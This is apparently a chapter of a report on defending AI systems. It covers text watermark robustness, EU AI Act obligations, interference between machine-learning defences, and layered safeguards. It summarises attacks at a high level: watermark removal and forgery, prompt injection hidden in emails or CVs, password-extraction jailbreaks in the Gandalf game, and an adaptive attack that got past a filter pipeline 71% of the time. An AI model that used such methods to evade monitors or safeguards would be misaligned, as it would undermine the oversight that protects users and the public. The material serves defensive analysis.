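Anthropic moved first, and in August began to watermark text from newly launched Claude models worldwide. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID. Many users objected. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out that Google already seemed to be doing much the same with Gemini, which suggests that people react more to the announcement of a watermark than to its effect on their text.

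OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, sets out the plan:

- Eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex would carry the watermark in the EU within weeks.
- Companies that build on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere in the world, but it would stay off unless they did.
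- Only approved researchers and expert organisations could use the detector.

textGrain also nudges the model's choice of words. Its lead author, Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania, explained the idea to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to say that the weather is warm or cold. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the chance is still 50%.

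A developer that uses only one key still changes the odds of the model's next word. In some earlier methods, the key and the preceding words could determine the next word completely, so a user who asked the same question twice might get the same answer. textGrain measures how much randomness the watermark uses up and keeps that amount within a set budget. A bigger budget makes the text easier to detect but less varied. OpenAI reports no meaningful loss of performance on standard benchmarks.

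OpenAI's caution about where to apply the watermark fits its 2023 survey. In the EU, rivals must also mark their output, so users who dislike marks have less reason to leave than they do where rivals can still offer unmarked text. OpenAI itself says that starting in one region gives it room to learn, and *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

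The EU's extra time for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*, reported that day that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had produced a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors. The extent of OpenAI's rollout is also unclear. In early November, Hamamoto could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

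### How well the marks survive editing

In OpenAI's own tests, a text watermark quickly became harder to detect. For the figures below, OpenAI set the detector to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake.

| Passage | Share that the detector caught |
|---|---|
| About 150 words on psychology, unedited | About 80% |
| About 300 words on psychology, unedited | About 95% |
| About 300 words in the editing test, before any edits | 92% |
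| The same length, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same length, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Detection was also substantially lower for mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 statement, made without supporting figures, that its earlier method withstood partial paraphrasing.

The simple method from the start of this section helps explain the steep fall. Its detector checks each word together with the one before it, so a check is reliable only if both words are unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only about 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the pairs remain intact. The expected surplus of favoured words falls from 30 to about 17, and z falls from 4.24 to about 2.4. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 120 times, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone.

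A 1% false-alarm rate is high for many purposes, since it means wrongly flagging 10,000 of every million human texts, compared with 11 in the earlier example. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 are watermarked ChatGPT output. If nobody has edited those 500, the detector catches about 460 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500, so about one flagged essay in six is a mistake. If the students who used ChatGPT all replaced a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 85 and still wrongly flags 95, so more than half of the accused students are innocent. The university could require a higher score before flagging an essay, but the detector would then catch even fewer of the edited ones.

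Other researchers have studied deliberate removal. Hamamoto summarises three results:

- In *Mark My Words*, a comparison of several watermarks, Piet and colleagues found that rewording by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, removed even the most durable mark more than 60% of the time.
- Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an attacker could spend less than $50 on queries to a marked model, learn roughly how its secret rule worked, and then remove the mark more than 80% of the time.
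- Zhang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, no watermark can withstand every attacker. Roughly, someone who can make small changes and tell whether the text is still good can keep going until the mark has gone.

More worryingly, the second result also means that an attacker who knows the rule can add the mark to text the model never wrote. Someone could put a company's watermark on a hateful message so that the company gets the blame. A detected mark is therefore imperfect evidence that the model wrote the text, even when the score is far too high to be due to chance.

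One reply is that most people won't bother to remove a watermark. Piet and colleagues thought a student avoiding homework was unlikely to translate an essay and then reword it with a second model. This seems less convincing now that a single request to another chatbot can reword a whole essay. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, also mentions a developer who has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Still, many people paste AI text unchanged, and Li told Fan that catching this is the main practical use of textGrain today.

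Marks on images should last longer, though OpenAI warns that compression, cropping and other edits can weaken them.

### Who gets to use the detector

A public detector would help attackers as well as readers. Li argues that an attacker could submit a text, change a few words and try again until the detector no longer found a watermark. OpenAI instead cites the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms as its reason for restricting its text detector. Anthropic's detector was also still in a private trial in early November.

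Both reasons are sensible, but they mean that a teacher or newspaper editor may receive marked text and have no way to check it. A compromise would be to limit how many checks each user can make and to explain clearly what a result means. Li says that any wider access would need such conditions. OpenAI already runs public checking tools for images and audio.

Even a perfect detector would reveal less than most people want to know. Anthropic has warned that text can carry the mark even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that a proofread email gets a mark, while a publisher may be able to print a fully AI-written article without a label. OpenAI's detector likewise can't measure how much a person contributed, identify the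 user or check whether the text is true.

The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence of a text's origin. The text may be too short for detection, someone may have edited it, or it may come from another company's model or a downloaded one with the watermark switched off.

### What marking is worth to an organisation

Marking helps most against people who pass off unmodified output from a cooperating company's tools. For example, a shop that receives a photo of a broken vase with a refund request can upload it to OpenAI's checking tool in a few seconds. If the tool finds a mark, the shop has good reason to ask questions, although the customer may only have used ChatGPT to brighten the picture. If it finds nothing, the photo could still be a fake from another company's image generator.

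The fifty invented reviews from the first section are a harder case because each might be only 60 words long. If 65% of the words in a review were favoured ones, its z would be about 2.3, and about one honest review in 100 would score that high by chance. But a review site that already suspected the fifty, perhaps because they came from one account, could test them together. Across 3,000 words, the same bias gives a z of about 16, which is too high to be plausibly due to chance. This test would work only if the site had access to the detector and the employee had used a marked model and pasted the reviews unchanged.

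Switching on a watermark is inexpensive for a company that builds its product on a rented model. The main expense is the staff time to retest the product and tell customers about the change, and judging by Google's figures, there is almost no loss of speed or quality. But the company gains less than it might expect if it can't use the detector itself. A log of the model, date and prompt would be a better way to find out later which documents its assistant wrote. Hamamoto recommends keeping one and treats the watermark as a backup. A log can also cover short messages and code, where the watermark is weakest.

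Marking AI output does not protect the assistant from attack, and criminals who write phishing emails can choose a model without a watermark. A company should therefore treat marking as part of publishing AI content honestly and meeting its legal duties, not as a substitute for controls on what the assistant can read, change or send.

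## Defences required by law: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some defences compulsory, whether or not they would save a company money, so a company cannot decide which defences to buy first only by comparing expected losses. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages on fixed dates.

Most of these duties depend on whether a company is a provider or a deployer. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers from the European Commission, explains the difference. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Providers outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use their systems' output.

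| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing and cybersecurity of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Providers of those models | 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Hidden, machine-readable marks on generated content (Article 50) | Providers of systems that generate it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
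| Visible labels on deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15) | Providers of those systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | €15 million or 3% |

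The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models and high-risk systems is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers the fines for general-purpose models, and Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* covers those for providers of high-risk systems.

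### Testing the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models whose abilities or reach could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The law therefore requires red teaming and some security for the weights, both of which the largest developers already had.

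The article sets no pass mark for the tests. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity but, unlike RAND's levels, does not specify an attacker that the model must withstand. Until a European standard exists, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice for general-purpose models.

That code's signatories have discussed whether a developer may release a riskier model because its competitors have done so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said at a July 2026 meeting that this would be acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards.

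### What Article 15 requires against adversarial examples

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components, attacks on confidentiality, flaws in the model and adversarial examples. The article defines adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". On a plain reading, that covers an email with hidden instructions as well as an altered picture.

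Article 15 lets providers use adversarial training, filters, tight permissions or any other technique, alone or in combination, as long as the measures suit the risks. This flexibility is sensible, since a law that had required a particular prompt-injection detector in 2024 would probably be outdated now. But it leaves authorities without a clear test of compliance. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but a fixed benchmark would have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed.

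The word "robustness" could also mislead a buyer. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use it for resistance to both deliberate attacks and accidental changes in the data. Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. A hiring tool that copes well with badly scanned CVs may therefore be robust in Article 15's sense and still follow an instruction that an applicant has hidden in white text.

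The company email assistant from the first section would not normally be high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it, even if it received many poisoned emails. Article 15 probably would apply if the company used the assistant to rank job applicants.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and warns companies not to treat it as a general pause.

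According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were not ready on time. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

Some systems may also not have to comply even after the new dates. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, Article 15 will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. This gives providers a reason to launch early and change little, which is bad for security because attackers keep changing their methods. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

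Providers got much less extra time for marking. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add hidden marks, while newer systems needed them from the start. This four-month extension did not cover visible labels, so deployers had to label deepfakes from 2 August. Nobody has to go back and label content made before 2 August.

The marking duty and the first high-risk duties were originally due to start on the same day. Marking now comes a year or more earlier because the high-risk rules were delayed, not because lawmakers judged unmarked images more dangerous than an insecure hiring tool.

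The Omnibus also added the ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can predictably and repeatedly get such images from it. The amendment's introduction lists refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and calls for providers to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. EU law therefore comes close to requiring a defence against jailbreaks for this one harm. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for the other duties in the table.

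### The Code of Practice on marking and labelling

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but doesn't specify how providers should make them. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to provide that guidance, and later judged it adequate for showing compliance.

Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains the reasoning. No single technique can yet meet all four requirements, so the Code generally asks for two layers:

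- Signed and time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA currently fits the description.
- An imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

Providers may add fingerprinting or logging, but neither is enough on its own. Fingerprinting stores a compact description of each output so that someone can later look for a match, while logging keeps a record of what the system produced. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes fingerprinting as better for images and audio, and logging as better for text.

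Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) adds that the Code exempts texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, from marking. An employee who requested fifty 60-word fake reviews one at a time would therefore get fifty unmarked texts, even from a provider that followed the Code. The exemption is reasonable because detection is unreliable at that length, but it leaves one of the most common kinds of deceptive text unmarked.

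Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free. They may limit the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until the technology improves. By 2 February 2027 they should have a shared system so that people don't have to try every company's detector.

Deployers have different duties, because ordinary viewers can't see a hidden mark. They must show an "AI" icon or an equivalent label on deepfakes, which the Act limits to realistic images, audio and video. Under the Code, audio-only deepfakes should start with a short spoken notice. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance, which takes more than running a spellchecker, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

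### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. Provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and deployer signatories include Getty Images, Lenovo and Lufthansa.

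xAI, Amazon, Apple and Adobe are not on the list. They have the same legal duties as everyone else but must show in some other way that their marks are good enough, and they may face more requests for information. Their absence doesn't mean that they leave content unmarked. Adobe, for example, helped to found C2PA.

The number of signatories is also a poor measure of how much content carries a mark. Many signatories are small firms, and companies that only make detection tools can sign the provider section. The amount of marked content depends far more on whether OpenAI and Google apply marks reliably than on whether fifty more marketing agencies sign.

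National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office can inspect offices, demand documents and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that would be about €137,000 a day.

### What a company that only uses AI must do

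A company that rents an email assistant has no duty under these articles to attack the model, train it to resist injections or watermark its output. Its own duties are lighter:

- It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.
- It must label any deepfakes it publishes, and any unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest.
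- It must tell people when it uses AI to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric features.
- It must not use AI to make the sexual material that the Act now bans.
- If it uses a high-risk system, it will also have duties on human oversight, logging and incident reports, which Agent Liability EU lists under Article 26. The Omnibus delayed these along with Article 15.

A summary that the assistant writes for an employee needs no visible label. But if the assistant itself writes to a supplier, then under the Commission's guidelines its provider should design it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. According to Orrick, this expectation doesn't apply when a person has properly reviewed the message and sends it as the supplier's main contact.

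A company that uses another firm's model can easily become a provider itself. If it builds a customer chatbot on OpenAI's model and offers it under its own name, it is a provider and must make sure that the chatbot's output is marked, for example by switching on OpenAI's text watermark. A company that builds an assistant only for its own staff may also count as a provider, although the guidelines contain narrow exemptions for some business uses. It should check whether it is a provider before assuming that the vendor has met all the requirements.

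### Does the deadline pay for the wrong defence?

In the first section's example, limits on what the assistant could do reduced the company's expected loss from $200,000 a year to $20,000. Suppose the company also sells an image generator and has $60,000 to spend on AI security this year. The limits would cost $50,000 and marking its images would cost $40,000, so it can't pay for both. Without a legal deadline for marking, it would choose the limits and cut its expected loss by $180,000. With the deadline, it will probably mark its images first and leave the assistant exposed for another year.

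The best reply is that this calculation leaves out harm to people other than the provider. The European Commission justifies the transparency rules by citing the risks of fraud, impersonation, consumer deception and large-scale misinformation, and most of the victims are not the provider's customers. For example, if people used the company's images to cheat shops out of $400,000 a year in false refunds, none of that loss would appear in the company's accounts. If marks costing $40,000 helped the shops prevent a quarter of the fraud, the shops would save $100,000, but the company would have no financial reason to pay for the marks. A legal duty makes sense for a defence like this, whereas a company already has its own reasons to protect its files.

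This reply justifies making marking compulsory, but it doesn't show that marking should come first. Even with the shops' savings included, the access limits prevent more loss in this example. It would make sense for the company to spend $90,000 and do both, since each is worth more than it costs. The deadline does harm only if the company treats its security budget as fixed, which is plausible when security budgets are nearly flat.

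The case for the duty is also stronger for images than for text, because a text watermark is so easy to remove by rewording that it may prevent little deliberate deception. Article 50 lets providers take the cost of marking into account. According to Orrick's summary, the guidelines accept that some measures may cost too much for a marginal gain. A small provider could use this to defend a cheaper method, though it would have to convince the authority.

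For most companies, the conflict should be small. Those that rent a finished assistant pay almost nothing for marking, and those that build on a large developer's model can often switch on its built-in marking. The burden is heavier for a small company that has trained its own image or voice generator, because it has to add the marks, provide a detector and document both. Such a company should budget for marking as a cost of selling in the EU, and decide separately how much to spend on protecting itself.

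## Whether defences work together: the Landseer experiments

A company that chooses its defences one at a time may find that one weakens another. Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, describe software from Purdue University that applies several defences to the same model and measures how well each still works. They started with 35 published defences, most of which they could not use:

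- 11 had no public code.
- 4 worked only on tables of data, not images.
- 6 had bugs that the team could not fix.
- 14 worked, and 11 of these went into the test system.

The 11 defences covered resistance to altered pictures, removal of suspicious training data, privacy, fairness, explanations of a model's answers and proof of ownership. The team tested more than 700 combinations of them on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos in ten classes.

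### How Landseer measures interference

In this study, interference means that one defence changes the performance of another, for better or worse. Landseer measures the model's ordinary accuracy and each defence's own score, then compares the results for a combination with those for the same combination minus one defence. A change of less than 2% counts as negligible, 2% to 5% as moderate, and more than 5% as severe. If an owner could detect a watermark 98% of the time, but only 90% of the time after adding a privacy defence, the interference would be severe.

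When a large combination shows interference, the software searches for the smallest group of defences that still produces it. This helps an engineer find out which defence to remove.

The 2% threshold seems too low. When Sharma and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result, they accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. Some of the "moderate" interference could therefore be chance, especially among 700 combinations, though the severe cases are more convincing.

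Defences conflicted in eight of the 15 pairs that the team compared with earlier research. Defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, so those applied after training may be easier to combine.

### Adversarial training and ownership watermarks

One conflicting pair was adversarial training and an ownership watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets a developer recognise a stolen copy of a model. To plant the watermark, the developer adds a 5-by-5-pixel pattern to a tenth of the training pictures and gives those pictures a chosen label. The model learns to give that label to any picture with the pattern. If a competitor's model does the same, it is probably a copy.

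A watermark can be a backdoor, which makes a model change its answer when it sees a secret pattern. Attackers also use backdoors to make models misbehave. Adversarial training conflicts with this kind of watermark because it teaches a model to keep the same answer when a picture is slightly altered. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies this as a general cause of conflict: one defence relies on a weakness that a later defence removes. Defences also conflict when a later one overwrites the changes an earlier one made.

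Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, had already tested adversarial training with two kinds of mark. One was a set of 100 unrelated pictures with labels that the model memorises. The other, "radioactive data", consists of training pictures with invisible changes that let their owner tell whether somebody trained a model on them. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Robustness is the share of attacked pictures that the model still classified correctly.

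| Mark | Mark's score without adversarial training | Mark's score with it | Robustness without the mark | Robustness with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pictures | 97% | 97% | 82% | 65% |
| Radioactive data | 0.202 | 0.003 | 82% | 81% |

Adversarial training removed the radioactive-data watermark, whose score fell below 0.01, the level the researchers counted as failure. The memorised pictures still worked as a watermark, but they made the model much easier to attack. The two defences therefore conflict, but the kind of watermark affects which one is weakened. Sharma and colleagues oversimplify this result when they cite the study as evidence that adversarial training suppresses watermarks in most cases.

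Szyller and Asokan tried to fix the problem by leaving the memorised pictures out of the adversarial training. Robustness rose only from 65% to 69%, and the watermark's score fell to 90%. Duddu and colleagues cite a more promising approach, building the watermark from larger alterations than the adversarial training covers.

An owner could also use fingerprinting, which looks for distinctive features the model already has instead of planting new ones. In Szyller and Asokan's tests, adversarial training did not harm the fingerprint, but the two conflicted in the Landseer experiments. Fingerprinting can also lead an owner to wrongly accuse someone who trained an independent model on similar data.

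These conflicts matter to a company that trains its own model, but much less to one that rents a model. If outsiders can't send the model any input, the company may not need adversarial training and can keep the watermark. The conflict is harder to handle when different companies own the two defences. A firm might sell watermarked pictures to a customer whose adversarial training then erases the mark, perhaps without either noticing.

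The result doesn't apply to content watermarks, such as the one Google puts in Gemini's text. Those come from adjusting the model's word choices as it writes, not from planted training examples, so the model has learned no watermark that adversarial training could erase.

### A helpful pair and a case where order matters

Some defences work better together. Landseer found that removing outliers (training examples that look unlike the rest) before adversarial training improved both defences' scores by more than 5%. Timing seems to matter, because a different outlier defence, which removes suspicious parts of the model after training, conflicted with adversarial training.

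The order of two steps can matter even within the same stage. When the team also used adversarial training, removing outliers before planting the watermark gave a much stronger watermark than removing them afterwards. Filtering afterwards probably throws out some of the marked pictures because they look odd. The outlier defence worked equally well in either order. Without adversarial training or a similar third defence, the order made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the weakened watermark was still strong enough to survive ordinary training.

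Testing only pairs would have missed this. But testing every combination takes a lot of computation, so Duddu and colleagues offer a short checklist that predicts conflicts without training a model. It was 86% accurate on 30 new combinations, compared with 36% for the simple rule of applying each defence at a different stage. (These figures give equal weight to combinations that work and those that don't.) The checklist is useful for ruling out bad combinations, but it can miss conflicts, as it did when it wrongly predicted that adversarial training would work with the defence that removes parts of the model.

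Landseer's individual results are a poor guide for a company with an AI assistant. They come from one small dataset and one old type of image classifier, and the tests included no language models or access controls. The team also kept each defence's original training method and did not tune the settings, so some conflicts might disappear with a little adjustment.

### When layers fail together

The defences around an assistant often work in sequence. A filter checks an incoming email, the model's training helps it resist hidden instructions, and another filter checks the action it proposes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains the common comparison of such defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

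Suppose each of three layers stops half of all attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is:

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

If three layers each stop half of the emails that reach them and fail independently, 25 of the 200 poisoned emails in the first section's example succeed. If the layers all share the same weakness, the same half gets past each one and 100 succeed, as many as with a single layer.

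Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such checks fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a check should block. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their mistakes had been independent, about 1.1% of the 560 would have got past both checkers, but 5.2% did.

Combining the AI checker with a set of 174 fixed rules worked better. The rules search an action's text for forbidden patterns and don't use a language model. On their own they missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, more than the AI checker did, but the two together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. A layer's own score can therefore be a misleading guide to what it adds to other layers. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the new rules caught nothing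 that a group of three AI checkers had missed.

No attacker adapted to the checks in this experiment. Someone who knows the rules could write an action that avoids them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of one unfamiliar set of actions.

Buying from different vendors may not make layers independent either, because some attacks are hard for every defence to stop. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied several jailbreak defences around one model. About 71% of the association between their failures came from how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful answer. Yang's estimates of the part due to shared difficulty were lower, at 32% to 62% depending on the method.

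An attacker can also target all the layers at once. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of filters that stopped every standard attack in one test of highly dangerous requests, but an attack adapted to the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time. The filters were small models, so the 71% figure isn't an estimate for commercial systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

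### What layers do to ordinary users

Every layer can also refuse legitimate requests. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, ICML 2025) measured both effects with an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. The researchers, who work for the security company Lakera, collected 279,675 prompts from more than 15,000 players over about five weeks in late 2024.

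The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models, all now old, and varied the order of three defences:

- a word check, which in the general chatbot version blocked any message containing "password" or "secret" and any answer containing the password
- an AI checker that read the conversation and looked for a leak
- detailed instructions telling the chatbot how to protect the password

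A final level combined all three defences. In the general version, 24.4% of players beat all three separately, but only 0.7% beat the combination. Some players may have given up before trying it.

Pfister and colleagues tested how much the defences overlapped by resubmitting players' final prompts to each one, leaving out attacks that a one-line instruction could stop. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three defences, while about 87% were blocked by at least one. The AI checker was weaker than expected. The researchers suspect this was partly because it used the same model as the chatbot, so the same tricks worked on both.

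They then tested the defences on 1,000 ordinary requests and on 60 harmless ones that they wrote to resemble attacks, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. The table gives the share that each defence wrongly refused when the chatbot ran on GPT-4.

| Defence | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless requests that resemble attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Word check | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| AI checker | 0.5% | 3.5% |
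| Detailed instructions | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All three | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The word check seems to have caused most of the harm, though the difference between 3.4% and 1.9% could be due to chance. A company that saw only the last row might conclude that it had too many layers, when replacing one crude check would solve most of the problem. The right-hand column is more relevant to an IT help desk, for example, which gets questions about passwords all day, than to a travel agency, which rarely gets them.

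Counting refusals can miss other damage. Even when GPT-4 didn't refuse, the detailed instructions made its typical answer about 15% shorter. Shorter answers aren't always worse, but a company should read some of them before deciding that an instruction has no drawbacks.

The rule for combining layers also matters. If any one of the three could block a message, the system stopped 87% of the attacks but accepted only 62% of the 60 harmless requests, averaged over the models. If all three had to agree to block it, the system accepted 99% of the harmless requests but stopped only about 15% of the attacks. The best rule was often between these two, depending on how much the developer valued security compared with usefulness.

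A system can also take a person's earlier messages into account. Ending a session after three suspicious messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all three layers. This rule suits a chatbot better than an email assistant, because someone sending poisoned emails can easily switch to a new address. The rule would also cut off some honest users who asked several suspicious-looking questions.

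Protecting one password in a game is much simpler than protecting a company's files, so the percentages won't transfer to an email assistant, but the method will. A company can send the same attacks and the same sample of real requests through each layer separately and record which layers block each one. If a filter blocks only attacks that another layer already stops, and also refuses legitimate email, the company should consider removing it. Before removing it, the company should test the remaining layers with attacks designed to get past all of them.

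## Setting the order and the owners: the AI Defense Matrix and a worked budget

A company that knows which of its defences overlap still has to decide who looks after each one and which to pay for first. Published frameworks help with finding gaps and assigning owners, but much less with setting an order, because that depends on what each company stands to lose.

### The AI Defense Matrix

In an article for SANS, Lenny Zeltser describes a day at a security conference in 2026 when he could not tell which vendors' products matched the controls he needed. He and Sounil Yu then designed the AI Defense Matrix, a grid that crosses eight kinds of AI asset with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to organising security work. The functions are:

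- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible.
- Identify: find out what the organisation has and what could go wrong with it.
- Protect: make attacks harder or less damaging.
- Detect: notice attacks and weaknesses.
- Respond: stop an attack and limit the harm.
- Recover: get systems and data back to normal.

The table lists the eight assets under the names Zeltser currently uses in *Making Sense of Security for AI*. The measures in the last column come from Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix*, which fills in all 48 cells of the matrix.

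| Asset | In the case of an email assistant | One measure from the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| AI workload platforms | The servers that run the model | Protect: check where model files came from |
| Coding and orchestration tools | The software and standing instructions that connect the model to email and files | Protect: allow only approved plugins |
| AI-generated code | Any scripts that AI tools wrote for it | Detect: find references to software packages that don't exist |
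| AI traffic | Prompts and tool calls on their way to and from the vendor | Identify: find out which AI services the company's systems contact |
| AI model | The rented model, or the company's own weights | Govern: evaluate the provider |
| Training data | Any company files used to train the model | Recover: restore a clean copy and retrain |
| Runtime data | Emails, retrieved files, prompts and memory | Protect: defend against prompt injection |
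| Agent identities | The assistant's logins, tokens and permissions | Respond: revoke its credentials |

An asset gets a row in the AI Defense Matrix only if defending it takes more than ordinary security. Office laptops therefore stay in Yu's older grid, the Cyber Defense Matrix. Two assets share a row if the same team defends both with the same tools, so rented models and a company's own models are in the same row.

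Zeltser and Yu suggest going through the cells, starting with Govern, and marking each as covered, partly covered or absent. Some gaps don't matter; for example, a company that trains no models can leave most of the training data row empty. Other gaps need a procedure rather than a product, since Zeltser's catalogue has no products for some cells.

The AI Defense Matrix also treats progress from left to right across its columns as a sign of maturity. That is reasonable as a description, but it would be a poor order of work for a company that has written policies but can't shut off its assistant. In a poll by the professional association ISACA (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. An attack that runs all weekend can do far more damage than one stopped in ten minutes, so it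 may be worth funding the Respond column before the Govern column is complete.

Zeltser wrote in the SANS article that he and Yu weren't certain they had grouped the assets correctly, and two of the eight rows have changed names since. A single attack can cross several rows. A poisoned email, for example, arrives as runtime data, manipulates the model and does its harm through the agent's identity. If three people own those rows, each may assume another is handling poisoned emails, so a company should also name someone to follow each major threat from start to finish.

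### Where the defences fit and who should own them

The first section compared the four defences with the list of controls in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). For each control, Google specifies whether "model creators", "model consumers" or both can implement it. A company that rents a model for its email assistant is a model consumer.

Neither framework names particular teams, so the last column below is only a suggestion for such a company.

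| Defence | Closest cell in the matrix | Who can implement it, according to Google | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | AI model, Protect | Creators and consumers | The vendor, with the company's security team checking its results |
| Access control for the agent | Agent identities, Protect | Consumers | Security team, with the product team |
| Red teaming | Orchestration tools, Detect | Creators and consumers | Security team for the tests, product team for the repairs |
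| Filter | Runtime data, Protect | Creators and consumers | Security team |
| Content watermark | None | Not on the list | Legal team, with the product team to switch it on |

Google's SAIF list assigns all five application controls, including an agent's permissions and the logging of its actions, to consumers alone. This is the most useful part of the list for a company that rents its model, because it shows which jobs the company can't leave to the vendor.

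Despite its name, Google's adversarial training control covers "training and testing", and a company that rents its model can usually do only the testing. The matrix puts vendor comparison under Govern in the AI model row.

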